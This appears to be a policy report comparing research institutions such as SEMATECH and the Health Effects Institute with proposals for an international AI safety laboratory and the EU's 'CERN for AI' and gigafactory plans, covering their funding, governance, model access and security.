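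In 1997 the EPA relied partly on these studies to set new national limits on fine particles. Industry representatives, members of Congress and some scientists demanded the original data so that others could check the studies. Critics argued that the researchers might not have properly accounted for smoking or lack of exercise, or that a few years of pollution measurements could not represent the air people had breathed for decades. But the researchers had promised the participants confidentiality, and they considered the data their own intellectual property.

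In April 1997, Harvard asked HEI to organise an independent reanalysis to resolve the impasse, and the American Cancer Society then offered its data as well. HEI's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study and the American Cancer Society* (2000) describes the procedure in detail.

HEI's board first appointed nine scientists to oversee the project. It excluded anyone who had worked on the two studies, but not people who had only expressed opinions about them. Two of the nine, Suresh Moolgavkar and Sverre Vedal, had published criticisms of the evidence. A separate advisory board, which included people from the EPA, Mobil and the United Auto Workers union, commented on the plans. In June HEI held a workshop for 75 people, including the original researchers and their critics, to identify the questions worth testing.

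Thirteen teams from the United States, Canada and Europe applied to do the work. The panel assessed their expertise and then checked for conflicts of interest, such as close collaboration with the original researchers or research meant to support one side of the dispute over the limits. It chose a team from Canadian universities led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa.

After several more months of negotiating access to the data, the parties signed an agreement in March 1998 that let Krewski's team use the original records in a secure computing facility. The original researchers kept ownership of the records. HEI and the team needed their written consent to share the records with anyone else, and had to return or destroy all copies at the end. HEI could publish the methods and results in full, and the original researchers could publish comments but could not take part in the reanalysis.

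The work had two stages. In the first, auditors compared a sample of the data with the original records, and the team tried to reproduce the published results. The auditors found only a few errors, none of which materially changed the findings, and the team's estimates were close to the original ones.

| | Original increase in deaths | Reanalysis |
|---|---|---|
| Six Cities Study | 26% | 28% |
| American Cancer Society study | 17% | 18% |

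In the second stage, the team looked for reasons that the results might still be wrong. They added factors that the original researchers had left out, such as exercise and marital status, and tried different statistical methods. Most of these changes made little difference, but three results complicated the picture:

- The association between particles and deaths was stronger among people who had not finished high school.
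- Cities near one another tended to have similar pollution and similar death rates. The association was weaker once the team allowed for this.
- Sulphur dioxide, a gas that also comes from burning fuel, was associated with deaths too. Including it reduced the association with fine particles.

The team concluded that more than one pollutant might be responsible. A special panel of the Review Committee agreed and added that no single study of this kind could prove that air pollution caused the deaths.

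The reanalysis settled whether the original researchers had reported their data correctly, the main reason for demanding the records, but not whether the limits were worth their cost. A decade later Arnett (2010), in *The EPA's Fine Particulate Matter PM2.5 Standards Lung Disease and Mortality*, still dismissed the two studies because they had found "only a weak association". The paper, published by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market advocacy group, quoted the original figures of 26% and 17%. By then HEI had published an extended analysis of the American Cancer Society data, which confirmed the risk and suggested that deaths from heart disease might be much more common than researchers had thought, according to DieselNet's *New HEI study confirms health risks from particle pollution* (2009).

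### Payers who direct the research and payers who do not

| | SEMATECH | Health Effects Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Chip makers and, until 1996, the Pentagon | Vehicle and engine makers and the EPA |
| Who chooses the research | Executives and engineers from member companies | An independent board and a committee of scientists |
| Who judges the results | The members, by whether they can use them | A separate committee of scientists |
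| Who receives the results | Members first, then other companies | Everyone, on publication |

SEMATECH helped companies to avoid duplicating research and to pay for equipment they all needed. Letting the members decide made sense for this purpose, because they knew which machines were failing and would lose money if they chose badly. They could also change the programme quickly when the original plan did not work. Outsiders did not have to take SEMATECH's results on trust, since an engineer could see whether a machine worked.

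HEI deals with distrust between its funders. A car maker cannot test a finding about deaths from pollution in a factory, and it has a financial interest in one answer. The EPA may want a different answer because it has already proposed a limit. Both therefore have to give up control of the research to get findings that the other side might accept. HEI's design helps less with underinvestment, because companies get no product or head start for their money.

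An AI company that wanted better tools for testing its models could benefit from an institution like SEMATECH, though it would probably still keep its training methods secret. A finding that the company's model was safe would need to come from an institution more like HEI. The Six Cities agreement is a precedent for model access, since it let outsiders examine confidential material and publish their conclusions while the owners kept the material. But medical records are easier to lock in a secure facility than a frontier model is, and their owners had asked for the review.

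### How payers can still exert control

An independent board cannot make funders pay, and HEI's government money comes in grants that the EPA has to renew. According to EPA's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2019), the agency awarded it $25 million for 2015 to 2020, or about $5 million a year. If the EPA stopped paying and the companies continued, HEI would lose about half its budget. It would also depend entirely on industry for its core funding, and regulators would have less reason to trust it. Because the two sides contribute equally, either could threaten HEI's reputation as well as its income by withdrawing. Other funders can replace some of the lost money, but they have mostly supported special projects.

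The Pentagon's plan to leave SEMATECH in 1992 shows that a major funder may withdraw against the other members' wishes. SEMATECH could survive because its members benefited directly and were willing to pay more. The companies that fund HEI would have less reason to replace the EPA's share, since they joined partly to obtain research that the EPA would accept.

Funders can also influence an institution without threatening to leave. At SEMATECH, DARPA changed the budget before releasing its first grant, and large companies reportedly had more say over the research than small ones. Irwin and Klenow reported the economist Linda Cohen's criticism that subsidised consortia tend to favour research that members can profit from over research of general use.

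The evidence that HEI has resisted such influence is encouraging but limited. The claims that it is completely autonomous come from HEI itself, including its president, who had an interest in making them. The reanalysis is better evidence, because it upheld findings that industry representatives had challenged and also reported results that complicated the EPA's case. HEI also re-examined its own work after researchers found a fault in 2002 in the statistical model behind many air-pollution studies, including a large one that HEI had funded. It published revised analyses of that study and of others that the EPA had selected.

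Outside groups can still influence which questions HEI studies. Harvard requested the reanalysis only after pressure from industry, Congress and the EPA, so people with an interest in the outcome helped decide which findings would receive three years of extra scrutiny. HEI's committees could keep them from determining the result, but a study that no powerful group objected to might never have received the same attention.

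## Proposals for an international AI safety laboratory

Most proposals for an international AI laboratory take CERN as their model, rather than SEMATECH or the Health Effects Institute. Chatham House noted that CERN had inspired the design of international organisations in molecular biology and astronomy, and that some people expect the same approach to work for AI safety. But "CERN for AI" now refers to several different proposals. Some would have the laboratory build frontier models, others would have it only study how to make AI systems safe, and one would forbid anyone else to build advanced AI.

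### One label, many proposals

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus first proposed the idea publicly at the 2017 AI for Good summit in Geneva, according to GCSP, a security policy centre there. *A survey of the European Union's artificial intelligence ecosystem* (2021) summarises his argument that a collaboration as large as CERN would share its results with the whole world, make room for scientists from many disciplines, and have enough money for ambitious basic research. These are arguments for doing AI research well and do not concern safety in particular.

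The proposals have multiplied since then. *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development* (Wallsten, 2026) cites a count by Kevin Kohler of the Simon Institute, who found fourteen by 2025 and sorted them into four clusters, ranging from shared computing infrastructure to international facilities for safety testing. Governments have used the comparison too, as Switzerland did for the International Computation and AI Network.

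RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) identifies five concepts in scholars' proposals. It suggests assessing their value with Porter's five forces, which companies use to judge whether a market is worth entering. The forces are existing competitors, possible new ones, substitutes, and the bargaining power of suppliers and customers. A safety laboratory would be in a weak position by this test. It would need chips that few companies make and frontier models that their owners could refuse to provide, and its main customers, AI developers, could ignore its results.

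In 2023, Ho and colleagues drew a simpler distinction between two kinds of institution. An AI Safety Project would study how to make advanced AI reliable and harder to misuse, while a Frontier AI Collaborative would develop or buy cutting-edge systems and give its members access to them. An objection to building frontier models does not necessarily apply to a laboratory that only does safety research, although critics of a "CERN for AI" often have both kinds of institution in mind.

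### Laboratories that would only do research

Ho and colleagues proposed an AI Safety Project that would recruit leading researchers and engineers, give them large amounts of computing power, and obtain frontier models through agreements with the companies that own them. They modelled it on CERN and ITER but did not want governments to be its only members, because much of the expertise is in companies and civil society. They expected the American and British governments to start it with AI companies and civil society groups, since other countries were less worried about the risks. Membership would have to widen later so that developers elsewhere would recognise the results. The paper does not give a budget or a contribution scale.

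An earlier American proposal, for a Multilateral AI Research Institute, was less specific about safety. A national commission recommended the institute in 2021, and researchers at Stanford University argued for it the following year. The United States would have founded it with like-minded countries. Ho and colleagues thought it might eventually do safety research or even develop frontier models, but in 2023 it was still at an exploratory stage.

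Wallsten, who heads the Technology Policy Institute in Washington, proposed the smallest design, an institute of about fourteen resident scholars with roughly $12 million a year. It would hardly be a laboratory, as the scholars would study how companies and states compete over AI and which rules change their behaviour. Each year they would assess whether published safety policies constrain the companies that issue them. They would also build formal models of AI competition, prepare scenarios for regulators and investigate governance failures.

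None of this requires access to a company's models. Wallsten compared the institute with the RAND Corporation in the 1950s, whose strategists developed the theory of nuclear deterrence without enriched uranium. They needed to know how destructive the weapons were, how fast they could arrive and what the two sides wanted.

Wallsten's design also addresses funders' control of research. An irrevocable endowment would prevent a donor from withdrawing money after an unwelcome finding. If it paid out 4% a year, the endowment would need about $300 million to produce $12 million annually. The institute would have its own board and be located well away from any political capital. After five years, reviewers with no stake in the institute's survival would judge whether its work had demonstrably informed any decision by a government or company. If it had not, Wallsten would want the founders to revise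 or abandon the design.

Wallsten's proposed institute would avoid the problem of model access by not doing technical safety research. It could find out whether a company keeps its promises, but not whether the company's latest model is dangerous. It might not be a shared institution, because Wallsten left open whether it should begin from one country's point of view.

### Laboratories that would build frontier AI

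Ho and colleagues compared their Frontier AI Collaborative with Gavi, a public-private partnership that negotiates bulk vaccine contracts for poorer countries. The Collaborative could similarly buy access to AI systems for countries that companies serve badly, or pay for systems that work in their languages. A more ambitious version would give a neutral group of states control of its own frontier models. Experts could then study new dangers before similar models appeared elsewhere, and states might accept stricter regulation in exchange for access.

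Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, described a civilian project that would combine safety research with building frontier models. He had previously worked on policy at OpenAI and was a co-author of the paper by Ho and colleagues. A few companies and countries would begin the project and others would join as it went through four overlapping stages:

1. The members design and build chips and data centres secure enough to protect a model's weights from the most capable thieves.
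2. They pool their safety research, test one another's models and agree on the conditions for building more capable ones.
3. They combine computing power, staff and technical secrets to build AI well beyond human intelligence.
4. They distribute the benefits, for example through remote access or by releasing weaker versions of the models.

The order matters because technical secrets would be easier to steal if the members pooled them before securing the data centres. The first two stages amount to a shared safety laboratory, and the members could in principle stop there. But the main reward for joining, access to the world's most capable AI, comes only in the last stage. Brundage suggested releasing useful inventions along the way to keep up political support.

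He wanted the project to be so far ahead of everyone else that it could take its time over safety and a small rival that cut corners still could not catch up. He recognised that such a project could also concentrate power dangerously. His suggestions included public consultation on how the AI should behave, approval from more parties for riskier decisions, and leaving some decisions to people chosen at random. Without such safeguards, a member with its own secret AI project might use its vote to slow the others down. He had no firm answer on military uses and did not work out who would profit from the inventions.

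In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposed a partnership led by the United States with its allies and companies. It would start with a pilot project, absorb other frontier projects as it grew and eventually seek agreements with adversaries. Belfield estimated that by 2030 the data centre for one frontier model could need five gigawatts, as much power as the largest nuclear plants produce. Reaching that scale would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, which only the richest companies and states could afford. The estimate assumes that better AI will keep requiring much more computing power, and he accepted that the case for his plans would be far weaker if that assumption were wrong.

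Other designs have a regional or commercial purpose. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposes that a group of "bridge powers" build advanced AI together, and cites both CERN and Airbus as precedents. It argues that these countries' data protection and rule of law would help them sell reliable AI to industries that need to control the tools they use. The International Center for Future Generations wants a European laboratory for trustworthy AI with a budget of €30–35 billion over three years, roughly a thousand times as much per year as Wallsten's institute.

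The most radical proposal, published by Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis in 2023, is MAGIC, a consortium of states that would develop artificial general intelligence. No other institution in the world would be allowed to develop advanced AI. Member states would enforce this ban and share the benefits of the consortium's work, while companies could still make narrow systems for particular tasks. The proposal sets aside whether states would agree to the ban and what rules would enforce it.

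| Design | Purpose | Members | Money | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Project | Safety research | Governments, companies and civil society | Pooled contributions | Lent by companies under agreements |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Wider access to advanced AI | States and companies | Member states and development programmes | Bought or built |
| Brundage's project | Safety research, then building advanced AI | A growing group of companies and countries | Pooled resources | Members' own at first, then joint ones |
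| Belfield's partnership | Building frontier AI | The United States, its allies and companies | Public and private investment | Built jointly |
| MAGIC | Sole development of advanced AI | States that sign | Member states | Built by the consortium alone |
| Wallsten's institute | Research on AI governance | About fourteen scholars under an independent board | $12 million a year | Not needed |

### What a monopoly requires

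A laboratory that only does research needs money, staff and agreements on access. If an important country refuses to join, the laboratory loses some expertise and influence, but it can still do research. A monopoly such as MAGIC, by contrast, fails if even one capable country or company outside it continues to build advanced AI. Its founders therefore have to control non-members as well as serve members.

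The founders of an international laboratory with the sole right to build advanced AI would first need to define what others may not build. CERN's founders could name two accelerators in their convention, but a fixed definition of advanced AI would soon be out of date. Ho and colleagues pointed out that the previous year's frontier models were already outdated and widely available. A low limit would ban systems people use every day, while a high one might allow dangerous systems.

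The founders would then have to detect violations. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explained why computing power is easier to control than data or algorithms. Large data centres are hard to hide, chips are physical objects that a seller can withhold, and only a few companies can carry out some steps in making them. Belfield counted one to three companies at many of these steps, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each of the dual-use goods that the main nuclear export controls cover. He proposed barring states without a certified system of AI regulation from importing the most advanced chips.

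This control would probably weaken with time. Sastry and colleagues warned that better algorithms and hardware would undermine it, as would specialised models that are dangerous but need little computing power. Ho and colleagues cited estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance becomes about ten times cheaper every two years. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion to train would cost about $10 million four years later. Inspectors would then have to watch many more data centres, or the consortium would have to accept that outsiders could build models that had recently been forbidden.

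Companies would also have to hand over or stop some of their most valuable work. According to *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, an online essay, merging the leading AI companies would be much harder than creating a new institution, and even Mistral, a French company well behind the leaders, would probably resist. A merged project would also concentrate power in one place and give thieves a single target. A research-only laboratory would have to protect any models it borrowed, but its director would not control the only advanced AI in the world.

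In June 1946 the United States proposed a comparable monopoly over nuclear energy. The financier Bernard Baruch presented the plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. An international Atomic Development Authority would own or manage all nuclear activities that could lead to a bomb, and would license and inspect the rest. Only the authority could do research on atomic explosives, because Baruch believed it had to know more than anyone else to recognise cheating. No state could veto the punishment of a violator.

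The Baruch Plan failed because the United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working, while the Soviet Union wanted a ban and the destruction of existing bombs first. The Soviet Union also refused to give up its veto over punishments. The UN Atomic Energy Commission approved the plan in December 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it could not take effect without Soviet agreement. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

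Ho and colleagues listed the authority proposed in the Baruch Plan as one model for their Collaborative, while Wallsten called the plan naive. An international AI monopoly would face the same dispute over who gives up an advantage first. The leading country would want to keep its models until inspections worked, and its rivals would have to stop trying to catch up in the meantime. More parties would also be involved. Only one state had the bomb in 1946, but Wallsten counted dozens of states and thousands of companies involved in AI. There are few chip makers, which is an advantage Baruch did not have, but it helps only if the countries where they operate agree to use it.

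### Should enforcement come first?

*A CERN for AI is a distraction* opposes both research-only laboratories and those that build models, on the premise that AI safety mainly lacks enforcement and political will rather than research. Its writer helped to draft the Global Call for AI Red Lines, an appeal for binding limits on what AI systems may do or what developers may build. The essay argues that a new laboratory that tried to catch up with the leading companies would be politically realistic but would do little for safety. It says that pausing development and merging the companies would help, but considers this unrealistic.

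The essay recommends an international agreement on red lines, followed by an inspection body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets nuclear safety standards and carries out inspections. It argues that institutions usually develop in this order. The European Union, for example, passed its AI Act before it had defined every technical threshold, then set up an office to work on the rest. The nuclear example fits less well, because the IAEA began work in 1957, eleven years before states signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty that its inspectors now help to enforce.

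Enforcement also depends on research. An inspector who has no reliable test for a dangerous model must rely on what the company reports. According to Wallsten, methods for verifying AI agreements are still untested proposals. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but nobody had the evidence to tell whether the frameworks reduced risk. In a paper for Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, Frazier described a cycle in which research on risks leads to recommendations, then to regulation, and then to funding for research on the remaining questions. He concluded that an international body would do this research better than a national or local one.

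Belfield proposed a single International AI Agency that would both promote research and access to AI and develop safeguards and check compliance. It would grow out of cooperation between governments' AI safety institutes, and would begin by testing frontier models and later inspect data centres.

But better research would not by itself make companies act on it. In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic dropped a categorical promise not to train models above certain levels of capability without proven safeguards. Wallsten reported that the company explicitly cited competitive pressure as a reason. A laboratory could have told Anthropic which safeguards worked, but could not have stopped its competitors from going ahead without them. The essay's objection is therefore strong against a laboratory that only adds to general safety research, but much weaker against one that develops the tests an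 inspector would need.

### Models, staff and secrets

A safety laboratory without its own frontier models depends on AI companies for access to theirs. Ho and colleagues saw the difficulty of getting this access as one of the main threats to their proposed AI Safety Project, because companies have good commercial reasons to refuse. An outsider with enough access could copy a model's weights, train an imitation on its answers, or learn how to build another one.

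Many kinds of research need less than full access, as the opening section explained. For research that does need it, Brundage suggested specially designed remote connections or letting researchers work at secure sites. Outside researchers who study the internal workings of AI mostly use openly available models, which are somewhat behind the best ones. Secure visits would let them examine newer models without making the weights public. The Six Cities reanalysis used a similar arrangement for medical records, but its agreement covered data that no longer changed. An AI laboratory would need access to each new generation of models, and a company could refuse to renew that access after an embarrassing finding.

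The laboratory could avoid this dependence by building its own frontier models, but it would then compete with the companies, need much more money, and have to spend much of its effort keeping up. Studying slightly older models would be cheaper but might miss dangers that appear only in the newest ones.

The AI Safety Project could also weaken safety work inside companies by drawing researchers away. Ho and colleagues argued that researchers may understand frontier systems better when they work close to the people who build them, and that companies need their own safety experts. Five of the paper's eleven authors worked for Google DeepMind or OpenAI, one of them as an independent contractor, so they knew this work well, but their employers also had an interest in keeping such staff. Ho and colleagues suggested that researchers could hold posts in both places. They also hoped that the laboratory's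 prestige would attract people from outside AI safety, which would increase the total number of safety researchers.

Brundage drew the opposite conclusion from the argument about staff, because the best safety engineer currently helps only one company, which may not be the one with the most capable models. Borrowing staff from companies, as SEMATECH did, would suit a laboratory that develops safety methods. It would work much less well for one that judges whether a company's model is safe, because researchers on loan from that company would have a conflict of interest.

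Sharing models and methods could also spread dangerous know-how. To limit this risk, Ho and colleagues proposed restricting membership, giving researchers only the information they need and reviewing their work internally. But restricted membership keeps out countries whose developers the laboratory is meant to influence, and researchers who see only part of a system may miss how its parts interact. Brundage recommended experimenting with splitting technical secrets between teams so that one leak would reveal less, but he worried that too much separation would make outsiders distrust the project.

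These risks are greatest for a laboratory that builds and distributes powerful models. They are smaller for one that develops tests, and smaller still for Wallsten's institute, which would have no secret models to lose. A laboratory could therefore begin by developing tests and take on work that needs deeper access after its members had seen how its security worked in practice. CERN's founders similarly paid for a small planning stage before they committed to a laboratory.

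### Where diplomacy stands in late 2026

Governments have held AI summits in Britain, South Korea, France and India since 2023, but none has produced an international laboratory. The American and British governments, which Ho and colleagues had expected to lead, refused to sign the declaration of the Paris summit in February 2025. According to Wallsten, Britain considered it too weak on governance and security, while the United States thought it went too far towards regulation. He saw the 2026 Indian summit as a further move away from limits on development and towards broad economic themes.

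The United Nations established an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its task is to assess existing evidence, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for climate science, not to do original research, so it could help a laboratory decide what to study but cannot replace one. China has proposed a global AI cooperation organisation under its own leadership. Wallsten described this as an alternative to the Western summits, with an emphasis on sovereignty and on helping countries develop their own AI capacity.

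The dialogue between the United States and China lets officials talk, but it does not provide a joint research staff, a budget or access to each other's models. Such talks could lead to a shared institution, as American and Soviet talks led to IIASA, though that took about six years.

An international agency currently has more prominent supporters than a laboratory. *A CERN for AI is a distraction* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for a body like the IAEA at the Indian summit, and that Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for red lines with enforcement. Hassabis had earlier supported a CERN-like body for international safety research. Their statements do not oblige their companies to fund either institution or give it access to their models. An agency might eventually need its own laboratory. The IAEA has one near Vienna, where scientists analyse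 samples that inspectors collect.

The next summit is planned for Geneva in June 2027. Its hosts could put a laboratory on the agenda, but the founders would still have to agree on members, a contribution scale and access to models, and persuade private companies to share those models, which are their most valuable products. CERN's founders did not have to persuade companies to do this, and they still took three years to get from the resolution in Florence to a signed convention.

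## The European plan for a CERN for AI

In July 2024 Ursula von der Leyen, who was seeking a second term as president of the European Commission, promised a European AI research council that would pool resources as CERN does. The Commission is the EU's executive body, so it could propose such an institution and a budget for it. A Brussels think tank then produced a detailed design that included the price of the chips. By the end of 2026 the Commission was instead seeking bids for up to seven computing centres, with companies paying most of the cost.

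### The researchers' campaign

European AI researchers began asking for a joint centre in about 2018, through a network of laboratories first called CLAIRE and now CAIRNE. In 2020 the Commission suggested a "lighthouse centre" for AI, because no European centre was large enough to compete with the world's leading institutes. Times Higher Education's *Scientists split as Europe paves way for 'Cern of AI'* reported that Holger Hoos, a professor of machine learning and one of CLAIRE's founders, saw this as a step towards an AI equivalent of CERN. Three years later Hoos and Irgens, both on the network's board, wrote that the United States had increased its lead and that Europe still lacked scale and focus.

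In 2024, the Commission's scientific advisers recommended a narrower plan, a distributed institute called EDIRAS that would mainly help scientists use AI in their own fields. Hoos told Science|Business that he was "thrilled" to see the idea gaining support, but that this version lacked ambition and offered little to industry or government.

Von der Leyen's promise sounded closer to what the campaigners wanted. The Parliament Magazine's *Why EU's AI development needs a CERN moment* quotes her as proposing a council "where we can pool all of our resources". She left open what the council would do and what it would cost. An opinion article on illuminem warned that the researchers calling for a large AI project were hardly neutral, since they would receive much of the money. Most scientists who propose projects have a similar interest, as did the physicists who planned CERN, which is a reason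 to check their figures.

### Several bets on trustworthy AI

The think tank, the International Center for Future Generations (later renamed the Centre for Future Generations), published two reports. *CERN for AI* (Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, 2024) made the case for the laboratory and estimated its cost. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) added a mission, governing bodies and a legal form.

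The laboratory would study how to make general-purpose AI trustworthy and would also speed up useful applications. Juijn and colleagues did not want it to copy the American companies, which would still have more computing power and years of confidential experience. They thought these companies were largely imitating one another and that their shared approach was unlikely to produce safe AI. A public laboratory could run three to ten programmes on neglected approaches, such as building systems with mathematical guarantees about their behaviour or studying the internal mechanisms of existing models.

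Running programmes based on different ideas makes it more likely that at least one will succeed. Suppose that ten programmes each have a 10% chance of success and that one success is enough. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, if they succeed or fail independently, but it could be as low as 10% if all ten depend on the same idea. Petropoulos and colleagues similarly suggested that the laboratory could justify its cost even if only about a tenth of its programmes met their goals.

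The plan divides the work into basic research, large models, applications and hardware. It reserves at least 25% of spending on computing and staff for basic research, to keep money from drifting towards quick results. This is a useful protection against mission drift, but it would still let the laboratory spend up to three-quarters of that money on building and applying AI.

### What €31.5 billion would buy

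Juijn and colleagues based their budget of €30–35 billion over three years on a detailed estimate of €31.5 billion.

| Item | Cost over three years |
|---|---|
| 200,000 Nvidia GB200 "superchips" | €13 billion |
| Connections between the chips | €5 billion |
| Buildings, cooling and other physical infrastructure | €6.5 billion |
| 3,000 staff | €4.5 billion |
| Energy | €1.5 billion |
| Other operations | €1 billion |

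The first three items account for 78% of the total. Some figures are rough. For example, the stated assumptions about power use and electricity prices imply an energy cost of about €0.9 billion rather than €1.5 billion, though the difference hardly affects the total.

The estimate works out at €10.5 billion a year. Judging by Germany's share, CERN's members together pay about 1.23 billion Swiss francs (roughly €1.3 billion) for 2026. The AI laboratory would cost about eight times as much per year.

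That comparison is a little unfair, because the first three years include construction. Staff, energy and operations alone would cost €2.3 billion a year, less than twice CERN's budget. But paying 3,000 people an average of €500,000 each would cost €1.5 billion a year, more than CERN's members contribute in total. CERN still uses an accelerator it finished in 1959, whereas the chips would wear out or become obsolete. Petropoulos and colleagues gave their average life as four years, so replacing them at the same price would add about €3.3 billion a year.

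Juijn and colleagues defended the size of the budget by arguing that a cheaper laboratory would be a worse investment, because customers mostly want the best models and a slightly inferior one might earn almost nothing. Europe was also starting far behind. Its eight shared supercomputers had about 32,000 AI chips in total, mostly older types, while Microsoft reportedly aimed to have 1.8 million by the end of 2024. Even the proposed budget looks modest beside Microsoft's plan to spend $80 billion on infrastructure in 2025 alone.

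### Programme directors and political boards

Petropoulos and colleagues looked for a way to start many projects and change course quickly, because nobody knows which research will make AI trustworthy. CERN's founders didn't have this problem, since they knew which two machines they wanted. The plan borrows its approach from ARPA, the American defence research agency now called DARPA. Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, had recommended ARPA as a model in his 2024 report on European competitiveness.

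An ARPA-style agency gives unusual freedom to the people who run its programmes. In the European version, a candidate for programme director would spend three months refining a plan with a panel of independent experts. If the laboratory's leaders approved it, the new director could award grants, set challenges and choose partners for five to seven years, subject to reviews at agreed points. The laboratory would need its governing board's permission to add layers of management above the directors.

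Most programmes would work through universities and companies across Europe. Those that needed secrecy or long collaboration would use in-house teams. Petropoulos and colleagues cited ARPA's early computer network, the forerunner of the internet, as one of the agency's successes. Such examples show what the model can achieve, but not how often it succeeds. They also admitted it was too early to judge the newer British and German agencies built on the same lines.

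Member countries would control the laboratory through a board with one political representative each. The board would appoint the executive director, set the terms of membership and approve major decisions to build or release models. Votes could depend partly on how much each country paid, whereas CERN's members have equal votes. Two groups of independent experts would advise the board:

- The Mission Alignment Board would check whether the laboratory was keeping to its purpose and would publish parts of its audits.
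- The Scaling and Deployment Board would advise on building larger models and releasing them, and would audit compliance with the laboratory's safety rules.

Petropoulos and colleagues preferred politicians to scientists on the governing board because AI had become a political matter and they thought open political control was better than hidden influence. The drawback is that experts could warn against releasing a dangerous model, but governments that had paid billions and expected an economic return would make the final decision. The Health Effects Institute, by contrast, gives neither its government funder nor its industry funders a say over its findings.

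### Secrecy, sales and membership

The AI laboratory would publish much of its work but, unlike CERN, keep some results secret, because a powerful model could help criminals or hostile states. It would release its safer models openly and license riskier ones to approved companies. It would keep the weights of the most dangerous models to itself and let customers use those models remotely.

Juijn and colleagues took their security standards from RAND, whose five levels range from stopping amateurs to stopping the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. Open research would need only the lowest two levels, and sensitive work would need the third or fourth. Even the fourth level seems too low for a laboratory meant to build frontier models, since a foreign government might well make stealing them a priority. Juijn and colleagues accepted that the laboratory might need the fifth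 level later.

The secure part would include a unit to assess risks from other developers' models and pass warnings to the relevant authorities. The unit would be independent of regulators, so that companies would have less reason to hide problems from it. It is the closest thing in the two reports to a shared safety laboratory.

The plan also deliberately departed from CERN by including commercial work. Petropoulos and colleagues thought that Europe often failed to turn research into products, and that income from licences and spare computing power would help pay for the laboratory. Companies could also fund particular programmes in return for part of the intellectual property. They would have no votes, but their funding could still influence which programmes went ahead.

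The founding members would be countries in the EU and the European Economic Area, plus Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Full members could vote and use the most sensitive models. Partial members would pay less and take part only in less sensitive work. The members could suspend or expel a country that leaked technology or deliberately obstructed the mission. This would go further than CERN's expulsion rule.

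The think tank asked The Good Lobby, a non-profit group, to compare six existing models for the institution's legal form. It favoured a joint undertaking, a body that the EU can create for research partnerships without a new treaty. EuroHPC, the joint undertaking that runs Europe's shared supercomputers, began work ten months after the Commission proposed it, but it was slower to hire and had only 36 staff at the end of 2023.

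### Gigafactories and RAISE

At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, von der Leyen announced a partnership that would let researchers and companies develop advanced AI. She called it "akin to" CERN, according to Research Professional News' *‘Cern for AI’ seen as a positive step* (2025). Its main element is a plan for "AI gigafactories", very large computing centres where companies, universities and public bodies could train and run models.

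The Commission expected four or five applicants and received 77 proposals for 60 locations, according to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, in ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026). Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026) reported that the formal competition opened on 30 July 2026. It covers three large sites and four medium ones. Each medium site must have at least three times the computing power of Jupiter, Europe's largest supercomputer, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Europa zbuduje siedem gigafabryk AI. Polska chce zgarnąć jedną z nich*.

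Groups of companies, public bodies and investors will build the sites, and EuroHPC and 18 member states will jointly buy computing time from the winning groups. Infobae's *Bruselas aplaza al 3 de diciembre la convocatoria para las gigafactorías* (2026) puts the total investment at more than €30 billion, with up to €10 billion from EU and national budgets and at least €20 billion from private investors. The Commission had originally planned to spend €20 billion of public money, according to Lupa.cz's *Sliby vs. realita*.

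The EU will pay up to €1 billion for a large site and €500 million for a medium one, so its maximum contribution is

3 × €1 billion + 4 × €0.5 billion = €5 billion.

National governments must at least match the EU's money. Antena 3's *UE este gata să investească miliarde de euro pentru gigafabrici AI*, citing Politico, said that 18 states had pledged about €3 billion in total and the other nine nothing. Unless governments pledge more, the EU can contribute only about €3 billion too. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*, counted only about €1 billion as committed when the competition opened, and noted that the chips would still be American.

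The original deadline for bids was 12 November 2026. Infobae reported, citing unnamed sources, that nobody had bid by 22 October, though bidders for such large contracts often wait until the last moment. The Commission moved the deadline to 3 December, and then to February 2027 for the medium sites. By the end of November it had also extended the deadline for the large sites to 30 December, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*. The Commission still planned to choose the winners in early 2027. The first phase is due within 18 months of that choice, so the earliest sites might open in 2028. Juijn and colleagues had wanted their laboratory to match the leading companies by 2026.

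The idea of a research council led to a separate programme. In June 2025 the Commission was consulting on a strategy for AI in science. *A European Strategy for AI in science* (2025), by the intergovernmental laboratories CERN, EMBL, ESO and ILL, described that strategy as "paving the way" for such a council. The Centre for Future Generations again promoted its own proposed laboratory in its *Response to the call for evidence on a European strategy for AI*. The Commission chose to start with the Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE), a virtual institute launched as a pilot in late 2025. RAISE has no treaty or central laboratory, and it depends on Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, which awards grants through competitive calls. In these respects it is closer to the distributed institute that the scientific advisers had recommended than to the one that the campaigners wanted.

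### Is any of this a CERN?

Hoos and Irgens accused the Commission of playing with words. They listed six features they thought had made CERN successful, and found nothing like them in the gigafactories or the programme for AI in science. They described the programme as largely a bundle of grant calls. In *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026), CESAER, an association of universities, repeated their demand for a single centre. The think tank's plan would not fully meet Hoos and Irgens's criteria either.

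| Feature of CERN | The think tank's laboratory | Gigafactories |
|---|---|---|
| A treaty between states | An EU joint undertaking | Contracts with an existing joint undertaking |
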